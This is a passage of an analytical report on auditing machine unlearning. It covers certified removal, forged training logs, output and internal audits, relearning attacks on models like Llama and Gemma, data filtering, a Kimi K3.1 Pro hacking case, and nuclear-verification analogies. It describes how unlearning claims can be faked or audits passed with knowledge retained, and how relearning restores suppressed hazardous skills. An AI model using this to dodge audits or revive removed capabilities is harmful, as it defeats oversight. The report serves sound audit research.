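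ε also limits how well an auditor can tell unlearning from retraining. Suppose the auditor receives one model and has to guess which process produced it, when both are equally likely. At ε = 0.1, the auditor can be right at most about 52.5 percent of the time, whatever test they use. The limit rises to 73 percent at ε = 1 and to over 99 percent at ε = 5, which is almost no guarantee. A looser version of the definition allows a small probability, δ, that the bound fails.

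Guo and colleagues proved the guarantee for certain linear models, such as logistic regression, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. The training error of these models has a single lowest point, so an algorithm can estimate how removing one example would change the weights, then make that change. This leaves a small error that could reveal something about the deleted example, so the developer hides it with random noise added during training. The bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of deletions, so a developer who keeps deleting examples eventually has to retrain or accept a weaker guarantee.

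It is not enough for the unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones. In an example from the same paper, one weight is zero unless a particular item was in the training data. If unlearning leaves that weight at, say, 0.001, the model is almost identical to a retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that the item was in the data.

Neural networks, including language models, are harder to cover because their training error can have many low points, and a small change in the data may lead training to a different one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of recent methods with guarantees for such models. Some of the earlier ones needed a figure for how smoothly the error changes. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this figure as so hard to compute that needing it effectively rules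 out modern networks, and presents a method that works without it. The overview *SoK* (2026) reports that these methods typically train the model further while adding random noise.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built a test of whether a claimed ε is believable. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model and has it unlearn randomly chosen batches of data. The auditor tries to tell from the finished model which batches were unlearned and which the model never saw. If the guesses are right much more often than chance would explain, ε must be above a minimum that the auditor can calculate.

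For the methods with proofs, the minimum was very small and consistent with the claims. For four common methods without proofs, it was often above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, the permitted factor is about 5 followed by 21 zeros. The experiments used a standard set of small images and the text of Shakespeare. The audit can refute a claimed ε but cannot prove one. It also needs many training runs, which would make it extremely expensive for a large language model.

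Even under a perfect guarantee, with ε = 0, the model keeps whatever it can learn from the remaining data. Suppose 1,000 documents explain a technique and the developer has to remove ten of them. The definition compares the unlearned model with one trained on the other 990, which would probably know the technique. If the unlearned model didn't know it, an auditor could easily tell the two models apart, which would violate the guarantee. To remove a capability this way, the developer would have to find and delete every document that teaches it, including those that teach only part of it.

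Duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Xue and colleagues point out that a developer can delete one person's document and still have near-copies of it from other people, so the deletion may change very little.

### Proof that the developer followed a procedure

The number ε describes an algorithm and the range of models it can produce, not any single finished model. To rely on the guarantee, an auditor therefore has to know that the developer ran the algorithm.

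Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the final weights cannot show that data was unlearned, because different training data can lead to the same weights. Each training step adjusts the weights by an average over a batch of examples. In a model with a single weight that moves by the average of the numbers in each batch, a batch of 2 and 6 moves the weight by 4, and so does a batch of 3 and 5. If the 6 has to be unlearned, the developer could leave the model unchanged and claim that the step had used 3 and 5.

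Real batches are harder to match because each changes many weights at once. But averages over large batches vary less, so a substitute is easier to find. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for large enough batches from the same source, suitable substitutes almost certainly exist. In experiments with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the error in a substituted step was below one part in ten thousand in their units, and about one part in a million with the largest batches.

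The argument also applies to training logs. The developer already has the genuine log and would need to alter only the steps that used the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a process, and that the developer has to let outsiders check that process. Certified removal needs the same check, since its proof is of no use if the developer ran some other algorithm.

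Later work has made forged logs look less practical. An honest log cannot always be reproduced exactly, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this normal variation in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) and found that the errors in forged logs were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of normal variation would therefore catch the existing forgeries. Baluta and colleagues had earlier called for no tolerance, but Suliman and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the original hardware and software are no longer available.

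*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that the share of possible data points that could stand in for a deleted one shrinks at least as fast as the tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2. Here d is the number of values in each data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 10, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the upper bound on this share 100,000 times smaller. A forger who deliberately searches for a substitute might still find one, but it would probably look unlike ordinary data, so an auditor could notice it.

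These replies weaken the case against training logs more than the case against weights, because they depend on the auditor having the log and the data and being able to repeat training steps. They don't help an auditor who has only the final weights.

Cryptography could reduce how much the auditor has to take on trust. In their survey, Xue and colleagues describe one system that runs the training inside a protected part of a processor. It suits models built from separately trained parts, where the developer has to retrain only the part that used the deleted data. Another system produces a short mathematical proof that the computation followed the rules, and links the records so that nobody can change them later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging a training step. Xue and colleagues find that such systems still need too much computing power to scale easily.

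A certificate that a procedure was followed can be accurate even if the procedure was poor. A developer could run one of the four methods that did badly in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit, log the run honestly, and prove that it took place. The proof would still be valid if the developer also kept a copy of the original model on another machine.

### Tests of what the model does

Xue and colleagues say that verifying unlearning in large language models is mostly limited to testing their behaviour, because retraining one for comparison is expensive. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise says that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical check on the model's outputs instead.

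The survey groups the existing tests of behaviour into three families:

- Fingerprint tests look for a recognisable trace of the data. The data's owner may plant a marker before training, or the auditor may probe the finished model with slightly altered inputs.
- Privacy tests try to infer whether a particular example was in the training data, or to reconstruct it from the model.
- Performance tests measure how well the model handles the deleted data, or how its outputs differ from those of the original.

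Most of these tests only require sending the model questions, so a customer or regulator could run them without the developer's help. None comes with a formal guarantee, and Xue and colleagues rate the accuracy of all three families as unreliable, because results can change with the model's design or after a routine update. Privacy tests work best on unusual examples, which models tend to memorise, and often miss failures to forget ordinary ones.

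Planted markers have another weakness, as *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A marker's disappearance shows only that the model has forgotten the marked samples. Those samples are usually separate from the person's real data, and many unlearning methods make a model forget them sooner than the real data. The paper's alternative is to put a secret mark inside the person's own data and train the model to retain it. The person can then check for the mark using only the model's answers to questions. But the developer must include the marking step when first training the model, so the scheme cannot help people whose data are already in a trained model.

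A test can also produce a numerical bound. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates how often an image generator still shows a concept it was supposed to forget, then adds a margin for chance and another for mistakes by the software that judges the images. The margin for chance comes from a standard inequality. With n test prompts, the probability that the true rate exceeds the measured rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

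If the concept never appears in 1,000 test images, the inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3.9 percent, before any allowance for the judging software. With 10,000 images, the bound falls to about 1.2 percent. If the model showed the concept once in every 1,000 images on average, a test of 1,000 would have a 37 percent chance of missing it. The bound also applies only to prompts chosen the same way as the test prompts, and someone looking for weak spots would choose prompts differently.

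### Comparing the inside of the model

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a model can pass checks on its output while its internal state is unchanged. They propose that auditors compare the internal representations of the original and unlearned models, which are the patterns of numbers a network computes between its input and its answer.

Their method runs the deleted examples through both models and measures four things:

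- whether different units inside the network become active
- how far the internal representation of each example has moved
- whether each example still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference examples
- whether it still fits in with examples of its own class

Any further training changes these numbers, so the auditor also measures them on similar examples that the developer was supposed to keep. Under this method, the auditor accepts the unlearning only if at least two of the four measures changed clearly more for the deleted examples than for the retained ones.

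The method correctly recognized genuine unlearning 98.9 percent of the time when the request was to forget a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and 94.9 percent of the time when it was to forget individual examples spread across classes. It also did well on several kinds of false claim. For example, it rejected models that had unlearned the wrong data 97.6 percent of the time for class requests and 93.7 percent of the time for individual examples.

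The method did much worse when the developer had unlearned only part of the requested data. When a model had unlearned three quarters of it, the method accepted the model 84 percent of the time for class requests and 65 percent of the time for individual examples. When a model had unlearned one quarter, the rates were 7 and 4 percent. An auditor using this method could therefore easily certify a model that had not unlearned a quarter of the data.

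Zhou and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers and left its extension to models that generate text or images for later. The auditor needs the deleted data, the original model, and software that reports the internal representations accurately, but does not need the weights. A developer who wants this certificate therefore has to keep the model that still contains the knowledge, at least until the audit is over.

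### The claim that a capability is gone

The methods in Xue and colleagues' survey check for the influence of particular training data, and none of them directly tests whether a model has lost an ability. An ability may come from thousands of documents that nobody has listed, or from combining facts that are harmless separately. An auditor who could prove that every item on a list was gone would still have to show that the list was complete.

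The claim also covers every access route, including ones nobody has thought of. An auditor can make it more precise by stating who tried to get the model to perform the task, for how long, and with what access and tools. Recovery experiments, in which researchers try to bring the knowledge back, come closest to testing the claim. A regulator could use a statement that ten specialists with the weights failed to restore a capability in a month, but this would only be a test result, and the regulator would still have to judge how much more effort a real attacker might make.

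### Who asks for a certificate?

Researchers usually justify this work by citing privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 17 gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Article 5 requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to show that it follows the regulation's principles. Neither article mentions trained models or requires an unlearning certificate.

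In their survey, Xue and colleagues argue that a developer's claim to have complied with the right to erasure is unsubstantiated without trustworthy verification. This is a good reason to want certificates, but it does not show that any authority accepts them, and the survey names no regulator or court that does. It describes the auditor only in general terms, as the person whose data are at stake or an independent third party acting for users or regulators.

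The right to erasure also fits only some of the four claims. A person who invokes Article 17 wants their own data gone, so a certificate about influence, backed by evidence about the procedure, would come closest to what they need. A government worried that a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know whether the model still has that capability, and cares little whose documents the model learned it from.

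## What remains in a model after unlearning, and how easily does it return?

Researchers usually test recovery by relearning, which means training the unlearned model a little more and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Analysts similarly estimated how quickly stored warheads could be returned to use, and their estimates ranged from weeks for bombers to years for silos.

### Two measures of recovery

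The recovered share is the part of the lost score that comes back:

recovered share = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

The relearning cost ratio compares the unlearned model with a control, a model that never had the knowledge:

relearning cost ratio = training the unlearned model needs / training the control needs

Both models have to reach the same score with the same training material. A ratio near 1 suggests that the knowledge was removed, because the unlearned model has no head start, while a ratio near 0 suggests that it was suppressed.

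The numbers in this table are invented. Models A and B both scored 80 percent on a test before unlearning.

| | Model A | Model B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before relearning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Score after 50 training steps | 70% | 32% | 32% |
| Recovered share after 50 steps | 80% | 4% | – |
| Steps needed to reach 70% | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Relearning cost ratio | 0.05 | 0.9 | – |

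After 50 steps, model A has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, a recovered share of 80 percent, while model B has regained only 2 points. After 900 steps, B's recovered share would also be 80 percent, but B would have learned the material almost from scratch. A recovered share therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of training or the result for a control.

The cost ratio includes that control, but developers hope unlearning will let them avoid the expense of training one. Many studies report only how far the score rose. A ratio near 1 can also mislead if unlearning damaged the model so badly that it learns everything slowly.

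### Classifiers that had to forget a class

Image classifiers take much less compute to train than large language models, so researchers can more easily include a control. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to a classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes. With each method, they tried to remove the class "bird" on one set of pictures and "gas pump" on another.

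Jang and colleagues tested the unlearned models without retraining them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into separate features, to find the features associated with the forgotten class. For each test picture, they shifted these features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, with amplification, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. If the answer was again the forgotten class, such as "bird", the later layers could still use the features, and Jang and colleagues counted the unlearning method as suppression.

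On both sets of pictures, the same eight of the 12 methods went above 80 percent accuracy on the forgotten class in at least one of the three layers tested. SalUn, for example, went from 0 to 96.3 percent on birds, compared with about 99 percent for the original classifier. EU-K, which resets some of the network's layers, stayed at 0 percent in every test.

One of the 12 methods, retraining on the remaining classes, should have served as the control, but the retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from 0 to 99.6 percent. Jang and colleagues point out that the retraining started from a network already trained on a large general collection of images, and conclude that the network's knowledge of birds survived. That is plausible, but the test also feeds in features from the original model, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from those features rather than from anything the retrained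 model kept.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) avoided this problem by relearning without the original model or any real pictures. They left the layers that process the picture unchanged and retrained only the last layer, which chooses the class, on artificial data points. They also trained a control without the forgotten class. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The original model's average was 94.7 percent, and the recovered shares are calculated from these averages.

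| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 102% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 101% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 84% |
| Random Label | 12.8% | 71.6% | 72% |
| Negative Gradient | 7.5% | 56.8% | 57% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 35% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 24% |
| Control, trained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% | 35% |

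A control model that had never seen the class reached 33 percent, presumably because features learned from other pictures also help with the new class. SalUn's recovered share of 84 percent is therefore evidence that it left something behind, but SCRUB's 35 percent is not.

Two shares exceed 100 percent because the relearned models were slightly more accurate on the forgotten class than the original model. They became less accurate on the other nine classes, where Bad Teacher's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 88.2 percent during relearning.

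The two studies rank some methods in opposite order. Bad Teacher never got above 8 percent in Jang and colleagues' test but recovered completely in Dehghani and colleagues'. SCRUB reached 100 percent on birds in the first and only matched the control in the second. This may be partly because the studies used different networks. The methods may also have changed different parts of the network. If Bad Teacher mostly altered the final decision, retraining the last layer would help it recover, but repairing the middle layers would not.

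A certificate based on either test alone could therefore be wrong. Dehghani and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, a harder set of pictures with 200 classes, are another example. In the test without real pictures, eight of the ten unlearning methods recovered less than the control, which reached 39 percent, so an auditor might have passed all eight. But in an older test that uses five real pictures of the forgotten class, the control reached only 4 percent, and the ten unlearned models averaged between 37 and 86 percent.

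### Language models since 2024

Early relearning tests trained language models on the forgotten text itself, and a small amount of it could quickly restore the knowledge. However, a higher score after such training may only mean that the model has learned the text again. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites Deeb and Roger's *Do unlearning methods remove information from language model weights?* (2024) as evidence that forgotten knowledge can also return after training on text that has little information in common with it. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained in the model, because if the training text does not contain the answers, the model must have had them already.

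Later studies disagree about which text has this effect. The BLUR benchmark attributed it to text on the same topic, but the later *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the form of the text mattered more. Harmless sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones brought the content back even though they were about other people or things, while text about the same people or things in a different format did not.

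*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on a few samples of the forgotten text, or of related text, fully restored the knowledge, while training on unrelated text did not. The related text could be on a fairly different subject. Training on hazardous biology, for example, also brought back hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. The study also tried to read the forgotten knowledge directly from the models' hidden layers, but this failed on some models. An auditor who only looks inside a model may therefore miss knowledge that a little training would restore.

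Several studies from 2026 also make fairer comparisons between methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared versions of a model that scored almost identically after unlearning. Their scores after relearning differed, consistently in favour of one method. A certificate that reported only the scores before relearning would not have shown this difference.

A small rise in score after relearning can also have several causes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this with versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. It measured them with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a safer stand-in for knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Some versions gained little because the unlearning had barely changed them, so they had little to regain, and others because their general behaviour had collapsed.

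Accuracy rose by 27 and 30 percentage points for two methods that had changed how the model handled the forgotten topic and left the rest mostly intact. Guessing gives 25 percent on these questions, so a model that had dropped to guessing would be back at 52 to 55 percent.

Good scores before relearning have not guaranteed good scores afterwards. On one task with a 3-billion-parameter model, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting the right material and keeping the rest. The next best method scored 0.83. Both scores fell after a single pass of training on the forgotten text.

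Some newer methods slow relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with its method, DareU, regained the forgotten text more slowly than models treated with three older methods, but still faster than a model retrained without that text. The result closest to removal is in *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026), whose method adjusts each table of weights as a whole, while common methods adjust the numbers one by one. The models had to forget 10 percent of a dataset and were then trained on a tenth of what they had forgotten. The test measured how easily the start of an answer led a model to produce the rest.

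The best version stayed close to a control throughout this relearning. That is progress since 2024, when the main finding was that knowledge came back. But the relearning used only 1 percent of the full dataset, and a head start might still appear in a longer test.

### Two models that answer alike

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, shows most directly why tests of a model's answers cannot establish removal. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English text alone. The first model had to forget the Korean.

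They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control model on both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. Unlearning that targets only a model's answers could hardly do better. An auditor who could only send questions would have had almost no way to tell the models apart.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the control. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues present the results as learning curves and don't give a ratio of the training needed to relearn a skill to the training the control needed, but that ratio was clearly below 1 in both experiments.

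A third model in the experiment resisted relearning much better. It started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the control, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. It had behaved like the other two models, but its weights had never contained any knowledge of Korean.

Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues turned it into an unlearning method that doesn't need the control. They first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model with an ordinary method, then distilled that model into a fresh one. The fresh model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that the old one retains but that never appears in those outputs is mostly not transferred. With all three suppression methods they tried, the distilled model relearned the knowledge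 much more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the control.

How well distillation protects depends on how well the suppression step before it worked. One suppression method left the arithmetic model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was supposed to lose. Another left it with 80 percent and 1.3 percent, and distillation gave stronger protection after this second method.

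Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before repairing it by distillation. They replaced its weights with a mixture:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40 percent of its old value and receives some noise. A larger α made relearning slower, but the model then took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing as that retraining. The developer needed to label only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas perfect filtering would mean checking all of it.

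The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a larger Google model, with the WMDP questions. Relearning became slower, but the model lost almost 5 percent on a broad test of general knowledge, and some competing methods made a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, on text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data. A large developer could use more text, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be enough.

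### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted material. This is not unlearning in the strict sense, because the model has nothing to forget. A perfectly filtered model is the control in the relearning cost ratio, so its ratio is 1 by definition. The speed at which it learns the material is therefore a good estimate of the slowest relearning that unlearning alone could achieve.

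In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text. Their target was again a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the biology part of WMDP. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical words. The stricter version removed every flagged document, a little over 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In the milder version, a model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

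The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology questions, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training substantially better than the alternatives for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

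The comparison also bears on the dispute about harmless text. One alternative, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activity on forbidden topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. So a company that trains a circuit-broken model further on its own documents might unintentionally restore the knowledge, and a certificate issued beforehand would no longer be accurate.

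The filtered models' resistance has limits. The models had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the relearning test used, and O'Brien and colleagues say the test was not very large in absolute terms. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

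The biology questions also have flaws that can distort both measures. A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the questions that models could answer by such tricks. Even so, one kind of attack raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models were using another trick and had not recovered any biology knowledge. If so, a recovered share based on the multiple-choice score would be too high.

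Filtering training data seems to work better for facts than for habits. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not consistently become harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

### When the prompt contains the information

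A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use information given in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The models answered each question once without the relevant abstract and once with it in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well with the abstract.

Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how a model handles the topic, wherever the information comes from. Models with this safeguard answered poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking together therefore covered more cases than either did alone, but no model withstood a test that combined relearning with information in the prompt.

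If an assistant can search the web, it may make little difference to the user that a fact is missing from the assistant's weights. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search could also find the fact without the model. That is fair for a single fact on a public page, but less so for combining information from many technical papers, where a capable model would help most.

Supplying facts in the prompt can also be useful. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter sensitive biology out of the weights and supply it to approved researchers from a separate database. The company could later withdraw access to the database, which it cannot do with knowledge in weights that others have downloaded.

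### How much hacking skill did Kimi K3.1 Pro keep?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried leaving material out of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related text in one stage of the later training and to security tasks in the next, where the model practised tasks and was rewarded for success. For the public release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

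Moonshot then compared versions of the model on its own test. The model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, so that it could run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Version | Tasks solved |
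|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the security data | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |

The later training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Removing the data still doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

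General programming skill could explain much of what survived. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does, try something and learn from the error message. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of that. If this explanation is right, hacking skill differs from the biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, where removing a fairly small group of documents kept the model from learning it. A developer who wanted to remove the hacking skill might have to give up much of the programming skill too.

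Other evidence makes the explanation less certain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 56 percent for K3 to 61 percent for K3.1 Pro on a test of long programming tasks, a much smaller gain than the jump in hacking. But the two tests may respond differently to the same improvement. An exploit fails unless every step works, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can produce a large gain overall. With ten steps, for instance, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 98 percent would raise the chance of completing all ten from 35 to 82 percent.

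K3 had strong general scores but weak hacking scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safety filters block advanced hacking requests. K3 would then have seen few examples of such work. But K3.1 Pro reached 81 percent after Moonshot had removed security data from its later training. Unless the removal missed a lot of that data, a shortage of examples cannot fully explain K3's low score.

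Moonshot may well have missed some material about security flaws. Programmers fix these flaws all the time, so ordinary code contains many lessons about them. The published accounts don't specify how much material Moonshot removed or how it identified it, and they don't mention any filtering of K3's original training. K3.1 Pro may therefore have started with knowledge of software flaws that K3 already had but could not yet use well. In that case, Moonshot left in place the deepest layer, which is the knowledge from the original training.

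The scores come from Moonshot's own test, and the accounts don't include the number of tasks. If there were only 100, the 9.5-point gap would be about twice its standard error, and chance could explain a good part of it, but chance would be a poor explanation if there were 1,000.

Moonshot compared the two versions only at the end of training, so its figures give neither a recovered share nor a relearning cost ratio. The version trained with the security data scored higher, but the figures don't measure how much further training the released version would need to catch up. Outside researchers could measure this, because the released weights are now public on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

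## Which lessons from the treaties carry over to a certificate on a model?

A language model has rough counterparts to the three layers of a nuclear force:

| Nuclear force | Language model | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicle | Access route | Inspectors can count missiles. An access route is a way of using the model, and nobody has a complete list. |
| Warhead | Knowledge stored in the weights | Technicians can lift a warhead off its missile. Knowledge is spread across weights that also do other work. |
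| Fissile material | General skills, training data and earlier copies of the model | These restore the knowledge at very different speeds. |

The last pairing is the loosest because it groups three different things. Training data is most like fissile material, since a developer has to process it before it is useful. General skills are more like a country's engineers and factories. An earlier copy of the model resembles a complete missile with its warhead attached, because it works as soon as someone loads it.

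Suppressing a model's knowledge resembles destroying missiles and keeping the warheads, because the knowledge stays in the model. Removal takes the knowledge out, but even a true certificate of removal doesn't establish what the developer could use to put it back.

### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

Researchers have drawn on nuclear verification for AI, mostly to work out how governments could check limits on training. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no earlier study that compared verification in the two fields closely. Baker examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet arms limits, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking the specialised chips used in large training runs would pose problems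 no harder than the ones governments have already managed.

That record is a little less reassuring than it sounds. The INF Treaty is counted as a success partly because the United States detected Russia's banned missile, but on-site inspections had ended by then, and the treaty still ended after the detection. The preparations are also demanding, since governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them, and a modest first system that they could tighten later.

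Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out a fuller design. It separates two tasks, checking the uses of chips that a country declares and ruling out uses it does not declare. Six largely independent layers of checks would cover both:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
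- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. The design also leaves open whether a technical rule achieves its purpose even when everyone obeys it.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, used the INF Treaty as a case study and came closest to its solution of destroying the delivery vehicles but not the warheads. Hickey thought it more workable to limit the weapons platforms that use general-purpose models than to limit the models themselves, because the same model can serve a hospital or an army and its owner can easily modify it.

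Critics of the nuclear analogy say that software is intangible, hard to monitor, built by private companies and quick to change. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and replied that it is useful to find out why a nuclear method would fail for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that nuclear material and advanced chips are both expensive, countable and useful for peaceful purposes, but finds significant limits in each analogy. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, thinks a future AI treaty among many countries will need a new inspection system, probably a hybrid of those for the INF Treaty, chemical weapons and civilian nuclear material. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls the analogy methodological, not strategic, so methods of weighing evidence may transfer to AI even if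 the reasons for signing a treaty do not.

Much of this work concentrates on chips because models are hard to inspect. An unlearning certificate has to describe the model itself, and Baker found no obvious nuclear counterpart to checking software. The pairing of layers and the certificate proposed below are therefore inferences that go beyond what these writers claim.

### Named items, kept items and secrets

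A certificate covers only the items it names. The report on a destroyed SS-20 named a missile, so it established nothing about the warheads. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (2026) similarly limits a model's certificate to a declared set of deletion requests and to the weights as the computer stores them, rounding included. The checker certifies those weights only if it can show that they meet a standard fixed in advance. It can also return "inconclusive", in which case the developer may repair the model, repeat the computation or withhold the release.

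According to Baker, the IAEA's nuclear inspections were too narrow for decades because they concentrated on facilities that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones, and came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme.

What the owner keeps sets the time needed to regain the capability. The United States had the Pershing II's warhead back in production as a bomb about two and a half years after signing the INF Treaty, because it had kept the device. For a model, the fastest of the retained means is the one that counts:

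time to regain = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …)

Each t is the time needed using one retained item. Suppose a developer could reload an old copy in ten minutes, retrain the model on the deleted text in a day, or collect new text and train on that in six months. While the old copy exists, the shortest time is ten minutes, however thorough the unlearning was. Deleting the copy raises it to a day, and deleting the text as well raises it to six months.

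The answer also depends on who is trying to recover what was removed. The ten minutes do not apply to someone who has only downloaded the unlearned model, because that person never had the old copy. Similarly, diluting uranium would have stopped a thief but only delayed Russia.

Proposals to limit AI chips involve the same choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which countries would keep their chips and accept monitoring. They concede that a country could then break out of the treaty quickly, whereas one without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept this risk to preserve the useful things AI already does, and rely on inspection and enforcement to guard against it.

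Deeper inspection also exposes more secrets. In the 1967 field test FT-34, X-ray plates made inspectors better at spotting fake weapons but also revealed far more about the real ones. An auditor who can only send a model questions learns little that a customer could not. An auditor with the weights can run much better tests, but could also steal the model. For a relearning test, the auditor also needs the forgotten material, which may be someone's private data or hazardous documents.

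Treaty inspectors had partial solutions to the problem of checking weapons while protecting secrets. Under New START, Baker notes, the host put soft covers over the re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An auditor could similarly run tests on the developer's machines and take away only the scores. But the developer would control the equipment, which is also the problem with information barriers.

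Daley adds that even a narrow result can leak information. A series of routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when someone combines them with satellite pictures and hiring records. Better analysis makes such leaks worse, so a developer may respond to better auditing by offering less data.

### Access routes and copies cost almost nothing

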